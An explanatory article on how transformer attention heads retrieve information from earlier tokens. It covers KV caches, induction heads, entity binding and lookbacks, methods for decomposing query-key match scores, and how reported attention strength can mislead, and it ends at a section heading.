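# Attention heads as retrieval of earlier token information: what attention strength and representation analyses show

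## How an attention head reads from earlier tokens

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each next token from the ones before it. Much of the arithmetic inside a transformer handles each token separately. Attention heads instead carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next token. If a prompt opens with "Alice has daughter Beth" and ends forty words later with "Beth's mother is", the name Alice can reach the end only through attention heads.

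Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, often describe an attention head's transfer of information from earlier tokens as retrieval. They measure how strongly a head attends to an earlier token and how strongly a concept is represented in the vectors at that token or the current one. They use these measurements to argue about which information the model retrieved and whether it affected the answer. The strength of these arguments depends on the details of how attention heads work.

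### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

The model splits its input into a sequence of tokens and looks up a starting vector, called the embedding, for each one. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position. A layer usually has an attention part, made of several heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts compute something from the vector and add the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below. After the top layer, the model converts the residual stream at the current position into a logit (a score) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

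According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128. Heads can therefore write to separate parts of the same vector without disturbing one another, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. A head that reads from "Beth" in a middle layer is reading from everything accumulated in that vector, which may include information that heads in earlier layers brought in from other positions as well as the token's identity.

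### One head, step by step

Let $i$ be the current position and $x_j$ the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the head's layer. The head has four matrices, which are learned in training and are the same for every position and prompt. The query matrix turns the current position's vector into a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. The key and value matrices turn each source position's vector into a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head applies the output matrix $W_O$ last.

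The head scores each source position by the dot product of the query with that position's key, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides the score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, give the reason for the division: dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

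$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The resulting attention weights each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. They cover positions up to and including $i$, so a head can also give weight to the current position. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

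Because the output matrix acts linearly, the head can just as well apply it to each value before summing. That gives the form most useful for studying retrieval:

$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, (W_O W_V x_j)$$

Each term is one source position's contribution, equal to the attention weight times the transformed value. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) writes a whole attention layer this way, as a sum over heads and source positions plus one constant vector. The paper also accounts for a step that the formula does not show. GPT-2, the model it studies, normalises the residual stream before a head reads it. Most of this operation folds into the matrices, but it also divides each vector by a measure of its own spread, so the transformed value is not quite a fixed linear function of what the source position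 holds.

The formula splits into two parts. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it carries over. To illustrate this separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified attention-only models they study, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in computing the attention weights.

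To see how the two parts combine, suppose a head has three source positions with match scores (already divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$) of 2, 0 and 1, and the residual stream has only two dimensions.

| Source position | Match score | Exponential | Attention weight | Transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (3, 0) | (2.00, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) |
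| 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (2.00, 0.09) |

The head's output is (2.00, 0.09). If the residual stream at the current position was (1, 1), adding this output makes it (3.00, 1.09), ignoring the other heads in the layer. Position 3 contributed nothing even though it received almost a quarter of the attention, whereas position 2 contributed a little with less than a tenth.

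Position 3 still affects the output indirectly. The weights must sum to 1, so a token from which the head moves nothing can still lower the weights on the others. Without position 3, the remaining two weights rise to 0.88 and 0.12, and the output becomes (2.64, 0.12).

### What a head cannot reach

An attention head cannot read from later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly 0. The same masking applies at source positions, so the vector at a source position contains no information about the text that follows it. In "Alice has daughter Beth", the vector at "Alice" cannot encode at any layer that her daughter is Beth. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) points out that a feature for the complete relationship can appear no earlier than the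 token "Beth".

A head's layer also limits what it can read. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) makes this explicit by labelling each key and value with its layer and defining the pair as a projection of that position's vector at the same layer. A head in layer 10 can therefore read what layers 1 to 9 built at the source position, but nothing that layer 10 or any later layer adds there. Heads in higher layers can retrieve those additions and also match against them. Induction heads, which find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, depend on this kind of matching because they need a lower head to have already written to the source position. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

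A head adds its output only at the current position, so it cannot change the vectors at earlier positions. When a question follows a long document, the heads at the question's tokens have to use the document's vectors as the model computed them before the question arrived. Qin and colleagues gave models short descriptions of family trees and similar structures, then asked about relationships the text did not state. They found that the models mostly stored the relationships as links between pairs and combined the links only when a question required it.

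### Stored keys and values

Since earlier vectors never change, the model only needs to compute their keys and values once. *Cartridges* (2025) divides text generation into two phases on this basis. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores the key and value of every position at every layer in the KV cache. In the second, called decoding, it produces the response one token at a time and adds each new token's keys and values to the cache.

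*BeaconKV* (2026) describes a single decoding step. The model computes a query, key and value for the new token only. It compares the query with all the stored keys and the new key, takes a weighted sum of the corresponding values, and adds the new key and value to the cache. It does not keep earlier queries because later steps do not use them.

The cache is large because it stores separate key-value pairs for every token at every layer. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates its size for Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer. Each token has 640 key-value pairs, with 128 numbers per key and 128 per value, which take up 327,680 bytes in a 16-bit format. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up 42 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model's weights. The cache would be even larger if several heads didn't share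 the same keys and values, as they do in models like this one. Each head still has its own query, so heads that share keys and values can attend to different places.

Calling the cache a memory is more than a figure of speech. Beyond the new token itself, a decoding step receives the earlier text only through these pairs. Qin and colleagues call them the key-value memory and trace the route: the model encodes the stated relationships in its vectors, projects the vectors into keys and values, and a later query retrieves from those. If the prompt consists mostly of one body of text, the cache is in effect the model's representation of that text, as *Cartridges* observes. It is also a short-term memory. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) contrasts it with the feed-forward layers, whose learned weights persist from one prompt to the next, while the system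 discards the cache when it has finished generating. (Some systems do keep the cache of a prompt's opening, in case the next request begins with the same text.)

### In what sense this is retrieval

The idea of attention as retrieval predates the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, were working on translation systems that compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and translated long sentences badly. They instead kept a vector for every source word. For each output word, the system computed softmax weights over those vectors and took the weighted sum. They called this a soft search and wrote that the decoder could selectively retrieve the information. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 17.82 to 26.75.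 Each word's vector was used both for matching and as the content returned. The 2017 transformer paper generalised the scheme to separate queries, keys and values, and dropped the recurrent network, so that tokens attend directly to others in the same sequence. Interpretability researchers now use the account given by Elhage and colleagues, in which heads act independently, each adds its output to the residual stream, and their basic operation is moving information from one position to another.

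Attention closely resembles memory systems because it separates keys from values. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but contains nothing about it, and values to the text on the page. Training can make keys easy to tell apart and values useful once found. Stored information can therefore go unretrieved because no query matches its key. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) likens this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

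The head matches by content, since the model computes each key from what the source position holds. But models also encode position, so a head can favour a token because of its position. Kamoda and colleagues also show that part of the match score in GPT-2 depends on the source token alone, so a token that scores high on this part draws attention whatever the query is.

Retrieval by a head is also graded, because the head returns a weighted sum of values. A database lookup takes an exact key and returns one record unchanged, or reports that there is none. With the scores in the example above, a lookup for the best match would return (3, 0), whereas the head returned (2.00, 0.09). Gershman and colleagues note that picking only the best match would be ideal without noise, but that small disturbances could then switch the result to a quite different item. A weighted sum can also combine information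 from several words. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of translating "the man" into French as "l'homme", where the system needs both "the" and "man" to choose "l'" over "le", "la" or "les".

A head cannot return an empty result, because its attention weights sum to 1 even when every key matches badly. The excess weight often goes to an uninformative token, such as the first one in the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Many heads also retrieve at once. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes each head as a distinct memory channel with its own projections of the residual stream. The layer adds all the heads' results into the same vector, so the retrieved information is mixed with everything else at the current position, unlike a database record, which is returned separately.

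### Attended, moved, represented, used

Researchers can establish four different facts about an earlier token, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A head attends to a token if it gives that token's source position a substantial attention weight. In the example, the head attends to position 3 with a weight of 0.24.

A token's contribution is its attention weight times its transformed value. If the contribution is clearly different from zero, the head moved something from that token. Here the head moved nothing from position 3 but a little from position 2, even though position 2 had a much smaller weight.

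A vector represents a concept if we can read the concept from it, for instance by projecting the vector onto a direction or by fitting a probe, a simple classifier that takes such vectors as input. Representation is a property of one position at one layer and doesn't require an attention head. The residual stream at position 3 could strongly represent "female name" even if this head's value and output matrices map it to (0, 0). If the current position also represents that concept, it may have come from another head or from the current token.

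The model used the retrieved information if its output depends on that information. The contribution of (2.00, 0) from position 1 changed the residual stream, but if no later layer or logit depends on that direction, removing the contribution would not change the prediction. Showing that the model used the information requires an intervention, such as ablation, which removes a component's output, or patching, which replaces a vector with one from another run. Qin and colleagues altered a sparse set of key-value pairs in the memory, and the models' answers changed as expected from those alterations.

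## How a head finds the right earlier token

Because a head computes keys and values with separate matrices, the features that make a source position attract attention need not be the ones the head takes from it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, built a small task that separates the two roles completely. A single attention head receives 16 source vectors of the form

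$$x_i = A_1 z_{1,i} + A_2 z_{2,i} + A_y e_{y_i} + \text{noise}$$

Here $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ are random codes, $e_{y_i}$ marks one of ten labels, and the fixed random matrices $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_y$ place all three in the same vector. The vector at the current position contains the codes of one source position but no label. To solve the task, the head must use these codes to find the matching source vector and then output that vector's label. Trained heads reached 99% accuracy in most settings.

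A source position can hold the kind of information a head carries and still receive little attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. They asked the model when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Certain heads at the end of the prompt retrieve an option's letter from the tokens of its answer. All three options could presumably supply a letter, but the query matches a "correct answer" feature, which is present at "1945". When the researchers weakened this feature in the keys of option B and added it to the keys of A or C, the model's answer changed. In the reverse case, an attention sink, the key matches many queries but the value contributes very little.

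### Induction heads

The best-studied search of this kind continues a repeated sequence. After a text of the form A B ... A, an induction head raises the logit of B. One layer of attention cannot do this by matching content. The embedding at B contains B's identity and no trace of the token before it, so a query made from A has nothing at B to match. It could match the earlier A, but then the head would bring back another A. A lower head therefore has to write to B first, an arrangement that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call composition:

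1. At the first B, a previous-token head attends one position back, to A. It adds a mark to B's residual stream that amounts to "A came before me".
2. At the second A, a head in a higher layer turns A's identity into a query for that mark. The key at B contains the mark, so B gets a high match score.
3. The value matrix of the higher head reads B's identity, and the head's output raises the logit of B.

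B attracts attention only because of its neighbour, and what the head carries away has nothing to do with that neighbour.

Olsson and colleagues scored heads on both matching and copying. Their prefix-matching score measures how much, in a repeated random sequence, a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Their copying score measures whether the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. To test whether such heads matter, they measured how much a model's predictions improve over a long text by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads reduced this improvement, while removing most other heads appeared to increase it. Their explanation is that removing those other heads damaged ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for the context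 to help with. This makes it hard to use the measure to judge what any one head does.

Many researchers went on to treat induction heads as the main reason a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this claim on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They repeat a random sequence of 50 tokens, $r_1 \dots r_{50}$, and add up the attention weights from each token $r'_i$ in the second copy to the token after its match in the first copy:

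$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

The score is an average over 1,000 sequences, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. It measures only the matching half of induction, so a head could score highly without copying anything.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task illustrated by the examples in a prompt. To score a head as a function-vector head, they averaged its output over prompts with correct examples, then inserted that average into a prompt whose example answers they had shuffled. The score is how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

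The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores do correlate, however. In most models, function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, which confounded earlier ablations. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy on ten-example prompts more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the heads that were also in the top 2% for function vectors, removing the other top induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. On the older measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million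 parameters, although the difference shrank with size. A high induction score therefore shows that a head finds repeated tokens, but not that a given task depends on finding them. Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads through training and found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction.

If any task depends on induction heads, continuing a repeated sequence should. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a random "anchor" token recurs among other random tokens and also ends the prompt. They measured the probability that each model gave to the tokens that had followed the earlier anchors. In four transformers with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, they removed either the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads with the highest induction scores or the same number of random heads. Removing the induction heads reduced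 the probability more than removing random heads did in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and number of heads. The three exceptions were Qwen with one head removed and Gemma with one or ten.

The absolute changes were small. The largest was in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing 100 induction heads lowered the average probability by 0.00022, while removing 100 random heads left it almost unchanged. The relative drop was considerable, because Llama's probabilities on these prompts were only around 0.001 before any heads were removed. In Gemma, removing even 100 heads changed the probability by only 0.000015. Bajaj and colleagues found the same preference for earlier successors in Mamba and two other models built wholly or partly on recurrent layers instead of attention. A model's ability to continue a repeated sequence is therefore not enough to show that it has induction heads, and the evidence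 for them in transformers comes from the ablations.

In another of their experiments, the transformers had to match both the current token and the one before it to predict the next token. The prompt contained five three-token episodes with the same middle token, such as "B A H" and "X A M", and ended with the first two tokens of one episode. A head that searched only for what had followed "A" would find five candidates. All four transformers usually gave the highest probability to the last token of the right episode, so they were also using the token before "A". When the researchers removed induction heads, the probability often spread to tokens from the wrong episodes.

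### Retrieving who has what

The same difficulty arises when ordinary text describes several people or things in similar terms. If Alice has the book and Bob has the lamp, the model must answer a question about what Bob has with "lamp", although the text also mentions a book that someone has. The model needs some way to record which object goes with which person.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives a person's name and the paired attribute the same label, called a binding ID. They write the vectors at the name of a person $e$ with ID $k$ as a function $\Gamma_E(e, k)$, and the vectors at an attribute $a$ with the same ID as $\Gamma_A(a, k)$. To answer a question about a person, the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches the person's.

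They derive this account from two properties, which they tested by replacing internal vectors at the tokens concerned. The first is factorizability: the vectors depend only on the name or attribute and its ID, so a researcher can take the vectors for a name from one text and insert them into another. The second is position independence: swapping the vectors of two names between their positions leaves the model's answers unchanged, because each ID travels with its name. Together they imply that if a researcher swaps only the IDs of the names, and not those of the attributes, the model should answer that Alice has the lamp and Bob has the book. In terms of attention, a head uses the ID to find the right token and copies the attribute from it.

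*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how heads use such labels over several steps. In the stories it uses, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. It labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance, using what Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs.

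Retrieval follows a pattern called a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at the source position next to the payload, which is the content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the current position. The head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address, and brings the payload forward through its value and output matrices. Induction heads involve less copying. In a sequence A B ... A, the model copies information about the first A only to B, and the query comes from the second A itself.

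The model answers the question with two lookbacks in a row. The binding lookback uses the IDs of the character and the object to retrieve the ID of the right drink. The answer lookback then uses the drink's ID to retrieve the word for the drink. Prakash and colleagues tested this with activation patching, also called interchange intervention, in the 80-layer model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They ran each test on 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

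In one pair of stories, the drinks in the original are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee, the second drink. The other story uses different drinks and reverses the order of characters and objects, so the right answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token, a colon, from the tea story into the coffee story. In a further test, they did the same at the drink tokens, using vectors with the ordering IDs reversed.

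| Where they patched | Layers | New answer | What the vector held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colon | after 56 | tea | the retrieved word |
| Final colon | 34–52 | beer | a pointer to the first drink |
| Drink tokens | 33–38 | beer | the addresses and ID payload of the binding lookback |

The answer "beer" is informative because it is wrong for the original story and the word does not appear in the tea story. It makes sense only if the vector at the colon held something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. The change to "tea" after layer 56 occurred in all 80 cases. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56. They report the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

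Models also use labels other than order of appearance. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks of this kind, with more items to tell apart. They found that the positional signal works well for items near the beginning or end of a list but becomes diffuse in the middle. The two-character stories would not have revealed this weakness because they have no middle items. The models supplement the positional signal with a lexical mechanism, which searches by the identity of the item in the question, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the answer token.

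### Splitting a match score into parts

A match score is a single number, so it can't show which of these labels a head used. But the score is a product of the two residual streams, and researchers can split it if they can split the vectors. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j$$

Kamath and colleagues first rewrite each residual stream as a sum of features. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. If features $\phi_a$ are present at the current position with strengths $\alpha_a$, and features $\phi_b$ at the source position with strengths $\beta_b$, then

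$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_a \sum_b \alpha_a \beta_b \left( \phi_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, \phi_b \right)$$

Each term is the amount one pair of features adds to or subtracts from the score. The sum is exact once it includes terms for a constant and for whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and list them by size.

They applied the method to an induction example, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" to the last token match partly on a general feature for names and partly on a more specific one, "name of aunt or uncle". The specific feature comes from lower heads at "Sally", which match a query feature for first names with a key feature for titles that precede names, and so bring in the information that the previous token was "Aunt".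 This is the previous-token step of an induction circuit, but the information stored at "Sally" is richer than the identity of the previous token.

The researchers then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where certain heads compute their match scores, so the heads could still carry the name forward. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the heads, or fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers begin to attend in its place.

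A head can also match on several pairs of features at once. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the "Mary" feature in the query matched the "token after Mary" feature in the key, and the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. The two pairs interacted little.

The attributions explain the match score but not the attention weight, which also depends on every other position's score. In the earlier example, with scores of 2, 0 and 1, adding 10 to all three would leave the weights unchanged. A feature that raises every score equally would therefore look important in the list but have no effect on where the head attends.

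Franco and Crovella (2025) include this competition in their method in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. For a head that attends to a given token, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions those components write in, without which the head would not have attended there. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as a position's match score minus the average score of all the other positions. In the example, the three positions have relative attention of 1.5, −1.5 and 0, and adding 10 to every score does not change these values.

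Their directions come from the head's own matrices, so they don't need an autoencoder. A singular value decomposition splits $W_Q^\top W_K$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ for the query side and $v_k$ for the key side, each pair with a strength $\sigma_k$:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Usually a few of these terms account for nearly all of the relative attention. Since the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, each term splits further into contributions from individual heads and feed-forward layers. The same analysis found signals responsible for attention sinks. These signals came from the source token in GPT-2 and from the current token in Gemma-2 2B.

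Relative attention is only a linear substitute for the softmax, and using it selected components that had little to do with the attention weight. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) replaced it in a revised method, ACC++. This method treats every combination of one earlier component and one direction as a candidate signal and ranks the candidates by their effect on the actual attention weight. It then removes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recalculates the weight after each removal until the weight falls below a threshold. To trace a whole circuit, it repeats these steps for each head that supplied a signal. On one task in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components to 87.

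Such traces can show that a head attends to the right token for different reasons on different prompts, as one GPT-2 head did when two names changed places in a sentence. A language model wrote short descriptions of the signals, and these passed a statistical check for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they set the threshold by a rule of thumb, and that the method doesn't trace what led a feed-forward layer to produce a signal. Removing a signal this way shows that the head would have attended less without it, but not whether the model's answer would have changed. The researchers tested that separately for one task by ablating signals in the model, which often had a measurable effect.

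Lee and colleagues begin from the opposite end, with a feature that the researcher already suspects. For each query they take one key that matches it on the feature and one that does not, and keep everything else as similar as possible. They then average the products of queries and keys over many such cases and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_{\text{match}}^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_{\text{mismatch}}^\top]$$

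Whatever the two kinds of key share cancels out. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in which the query and key express the feature, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the feature occupies. In the small task with known codes, the method found the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both codes. When it did not, the codes occupied overlapping directions and the count was wrong.

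To test whether a head really searches by these directions, Lee and colleagues swap the corresponding part of two keys. If $P$ projects onto the feature's directions, the key of the token that the head originally attended to becomes

$$\tilde{k}_{\text{orig}} = k_{\text{orig}} + P\,(k_{\text{target}} - k_{\text{orig}})$$

and the target's key changes the opposite way. The values stay as they were. In the small task, swapping the directions for both codes moved all the attention from the original position to the target. Swapping random directions of the same number moved much less.

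The result was less complete in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Five categories took up one direction each, and swapping these directions moved attention, but not all of it, from an item in the requested category to one outside it. The heads must therefore also match on something else.

In a second test, the prompts placed nine objects in nine labelled boxes, and the model had to say where one of them was. Lee and colleagues separated two of the mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, one based on the order of the object-box pairs and the other on the object's identity. Order occupied two or three dimensions, and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part of the keys moved some attention to the wrong box, swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random directions had a negligible effect.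 For a single prompt, the method can also divide each box's match score into an order part, an identity part and a remainder. In one example the order part favoured a wrong box, an error that might not show up in the final attention weights. The method's main limitation is that researchers must know in advance which feature to look for.

### Changing what a head looks for

The interventions on keys changed which source position fits a fixed query, but researchers can also change the query and leave the source positions as they are. In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that check whether a statement such as "The color of a banana is yellow" is correct. One group can attend from the colour back to "banana" when the two fit together, and the other when they clash. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, without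 changing anything at "banana". The first group then attended less to "banana" and the second group more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) exchanged whole requests between prompts. They assembled 15 sets of retrieval tasks, including questions about stories, translation and computer code, in which any request makes sense with any context from the same set. For example, one prompt might ask for the city in its story, and another might tell a different story and ask for the main character's name. They ran the model on the second prompt but, at one chosen layer, replaced the last token's residual stream vector with the one from the first prompt.

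In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 32 layers, the result depended on which layer was patched. Before layer 13, the model still gave the name that the second prompt asked for. After layer 27, it gave the city from the first prompt's story, because the patched vector already contained that answer. At layers 15 and 16, it gave the city from the second story, as accurately as it answers ordinary questions. Neither prompt on its own leads to that answer. The vector at the last token must have contained the request for a city but not yet the city, and heads in later layers then used that request to retrieve the city from the second story's keys and values. The "beer" answers in the lookback experiment have the same explanation.

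Variengien and Winsor repeated the test on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, keeping only model-task combinations with more than 70% accuracy. In 98 of the 106 combinations, the patched model gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that it normally gives a correct answer. The exceptions included large models on an abstract induction task. The method also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the vector evidently encodes the question's meaning, not just its wording or position.

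A patched model might reach its answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. To check this, Variengien and Winsor wrote prompts that combined the first question with the second story and ran Pythia-2.8b on them without patching. The attention patterns and direct effects of late-layer components differed by less than 12% between the patched and unpatched runs.

The researchers also used the technique to correct errors caused by misleading text in some stories, which made the model name a planted city. The most effective version of this text reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5%, and patching in the request from a single clean prompt raised it to 97.5%. The researchers did not need to know the right answers, but they could not check whether the model had read the story itself correctly.

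The division between request and search holds for layers but not for individual heads. In Pythia-2.8b, the heads that retrieved the city varied with details of the story that should not matter. Some contributed to the answer when the city had one particular name, such as Cusco, but very little when it had any other.

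## What an attention weight measures

An attention weight is a relative share, so it depends on the competing positions as well as on how well the source matches the query. A weight may fall from 0.6 to 0.3 because the source matches the query less well, because another position matches it better, or only because the text has become longer.

Studies of retrieval usually report a broader quantity, loosely called attention strength, which has no standard definition. Researchers calculate it from weights or match scores and combine these over heads, tokens and positions in different ways, so two reasonable calculations can rank the same two tokens in opposite orders.

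### The same match in a longer text

Suppose that one source position has a match score (already divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$) 8 higher than every other position, and that the $n$ other positions all have the same score. The source's weight is then

$$a = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + n}, \qquad e^8 \approx 2981$$

| Other positions | Lead in match score | Attention weight | Weight relative to an even share |
|---|---|---|---|
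| 100 | 8 | 0.97 | 98 times |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.75 | 750 times |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.23 | 2,300 times |
| 100,000 | 8 | 0.03 | 2,900 times |

The query and the source's key are the same in every row. From the weights alone, a reader might conclude that the head found the token in the short text and missed it in the long one, but after dividing each weight by an even share, $1/(n+1)$, the reader would conclude that the head singles out the token far more strongly in the long text.

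When the number of distractors grows from 100 to 100,000, the source token's lead in match score stays at 8, so the head distinguishes it from the distractors equally well. But the attention weight, which determines how much information the head moves from the source, falls, making the source's contribution 33 times smaller. The lead would have to grow to about 15 to keep the weight at 0.97.

A model can't increase the lead indefinitely. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention over a whole text cannot stay sharp once the text is long enough, because the gap between match scores is limited. Real distractors also have unequal scores. A single near-match that scores 1 below the source takes more than a quarter of their combined weight. That is more weight than 1,000 of the distractors in the example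 would take together.

### Choices behind a reported strength

The cases below are invented. Each compares two source positions or spans, taken from different heads or prompts where necessary.

| Choice | Source A | Source B | Which is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match score or weight | score 6, ten others at 6: weight 0.09 | score 3, ten others at 0: weight 0.67 | A by score, B by weight |
| One head or the average of 100 | 0.90 in one head, 0 in the rest: average 0.009 | 0.02 in every head: average 0.02 | A in its strongest head, B on average |
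| Total or average over a span | 50 tokens at 0.01 each: total 0.50 | one token at 0.20 | A by total, B per token |
| Correction for context length | 0.20 among 10 positions: 2 times an even share | 0.05 among 1,000 positions: 50 times an even share | A by weight, B after correction |
| Prompt tokens or generated tokens | 0.10 from each later prompt token, 0 from the answer token | 0.01 from each later prompt token, 0.60 from the answer token | A over the prompt, B at the answer |

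Averaging over heads is probably the most damaging choice for a study of retrieval, because retrieval often depends on a few heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) averages the attention weight over every layer and head of several small models. In GPT-2, which has 144 heads, the average was 0.018 for a token 5 positions back and 0.0015 for one 80 positions back. A head that gave a token a weight of 0.9 would add only 0.006 to this average, and only at the positions where it did so.

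Dangal and Shakya's results also show how one unusual token can distort an average. The average weight fell steadily with distance and then levelled off, but it jumped at exactly 100 tokens back. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it was more than three times as high there as at 5 tokens back. Dangal and Shakya excluded this measurement because their sampling at that distance sometimes selected the first token of the text, which they found had caused the jump. They also attribute some of the decline at shorter distances to a fixed total of attention being spread over a growing context.

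The choice of current positions matters because of the causal mask. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 991 positions can attend to the tenth token but only 11 can attend to the 990th, so summing the attention each token receives favours early tokens. Some systems for shrinking the KV cache, such as H2O and SnapKV, use such sums to decide which tokens to keep. More elaborate measures still require most of these choices. Some multiply weights by the size of the value vectors, some follow attention through several layers (attention rollout), and others count how often a head attends to the token being copied (retrieval scores).

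### Attention sinks

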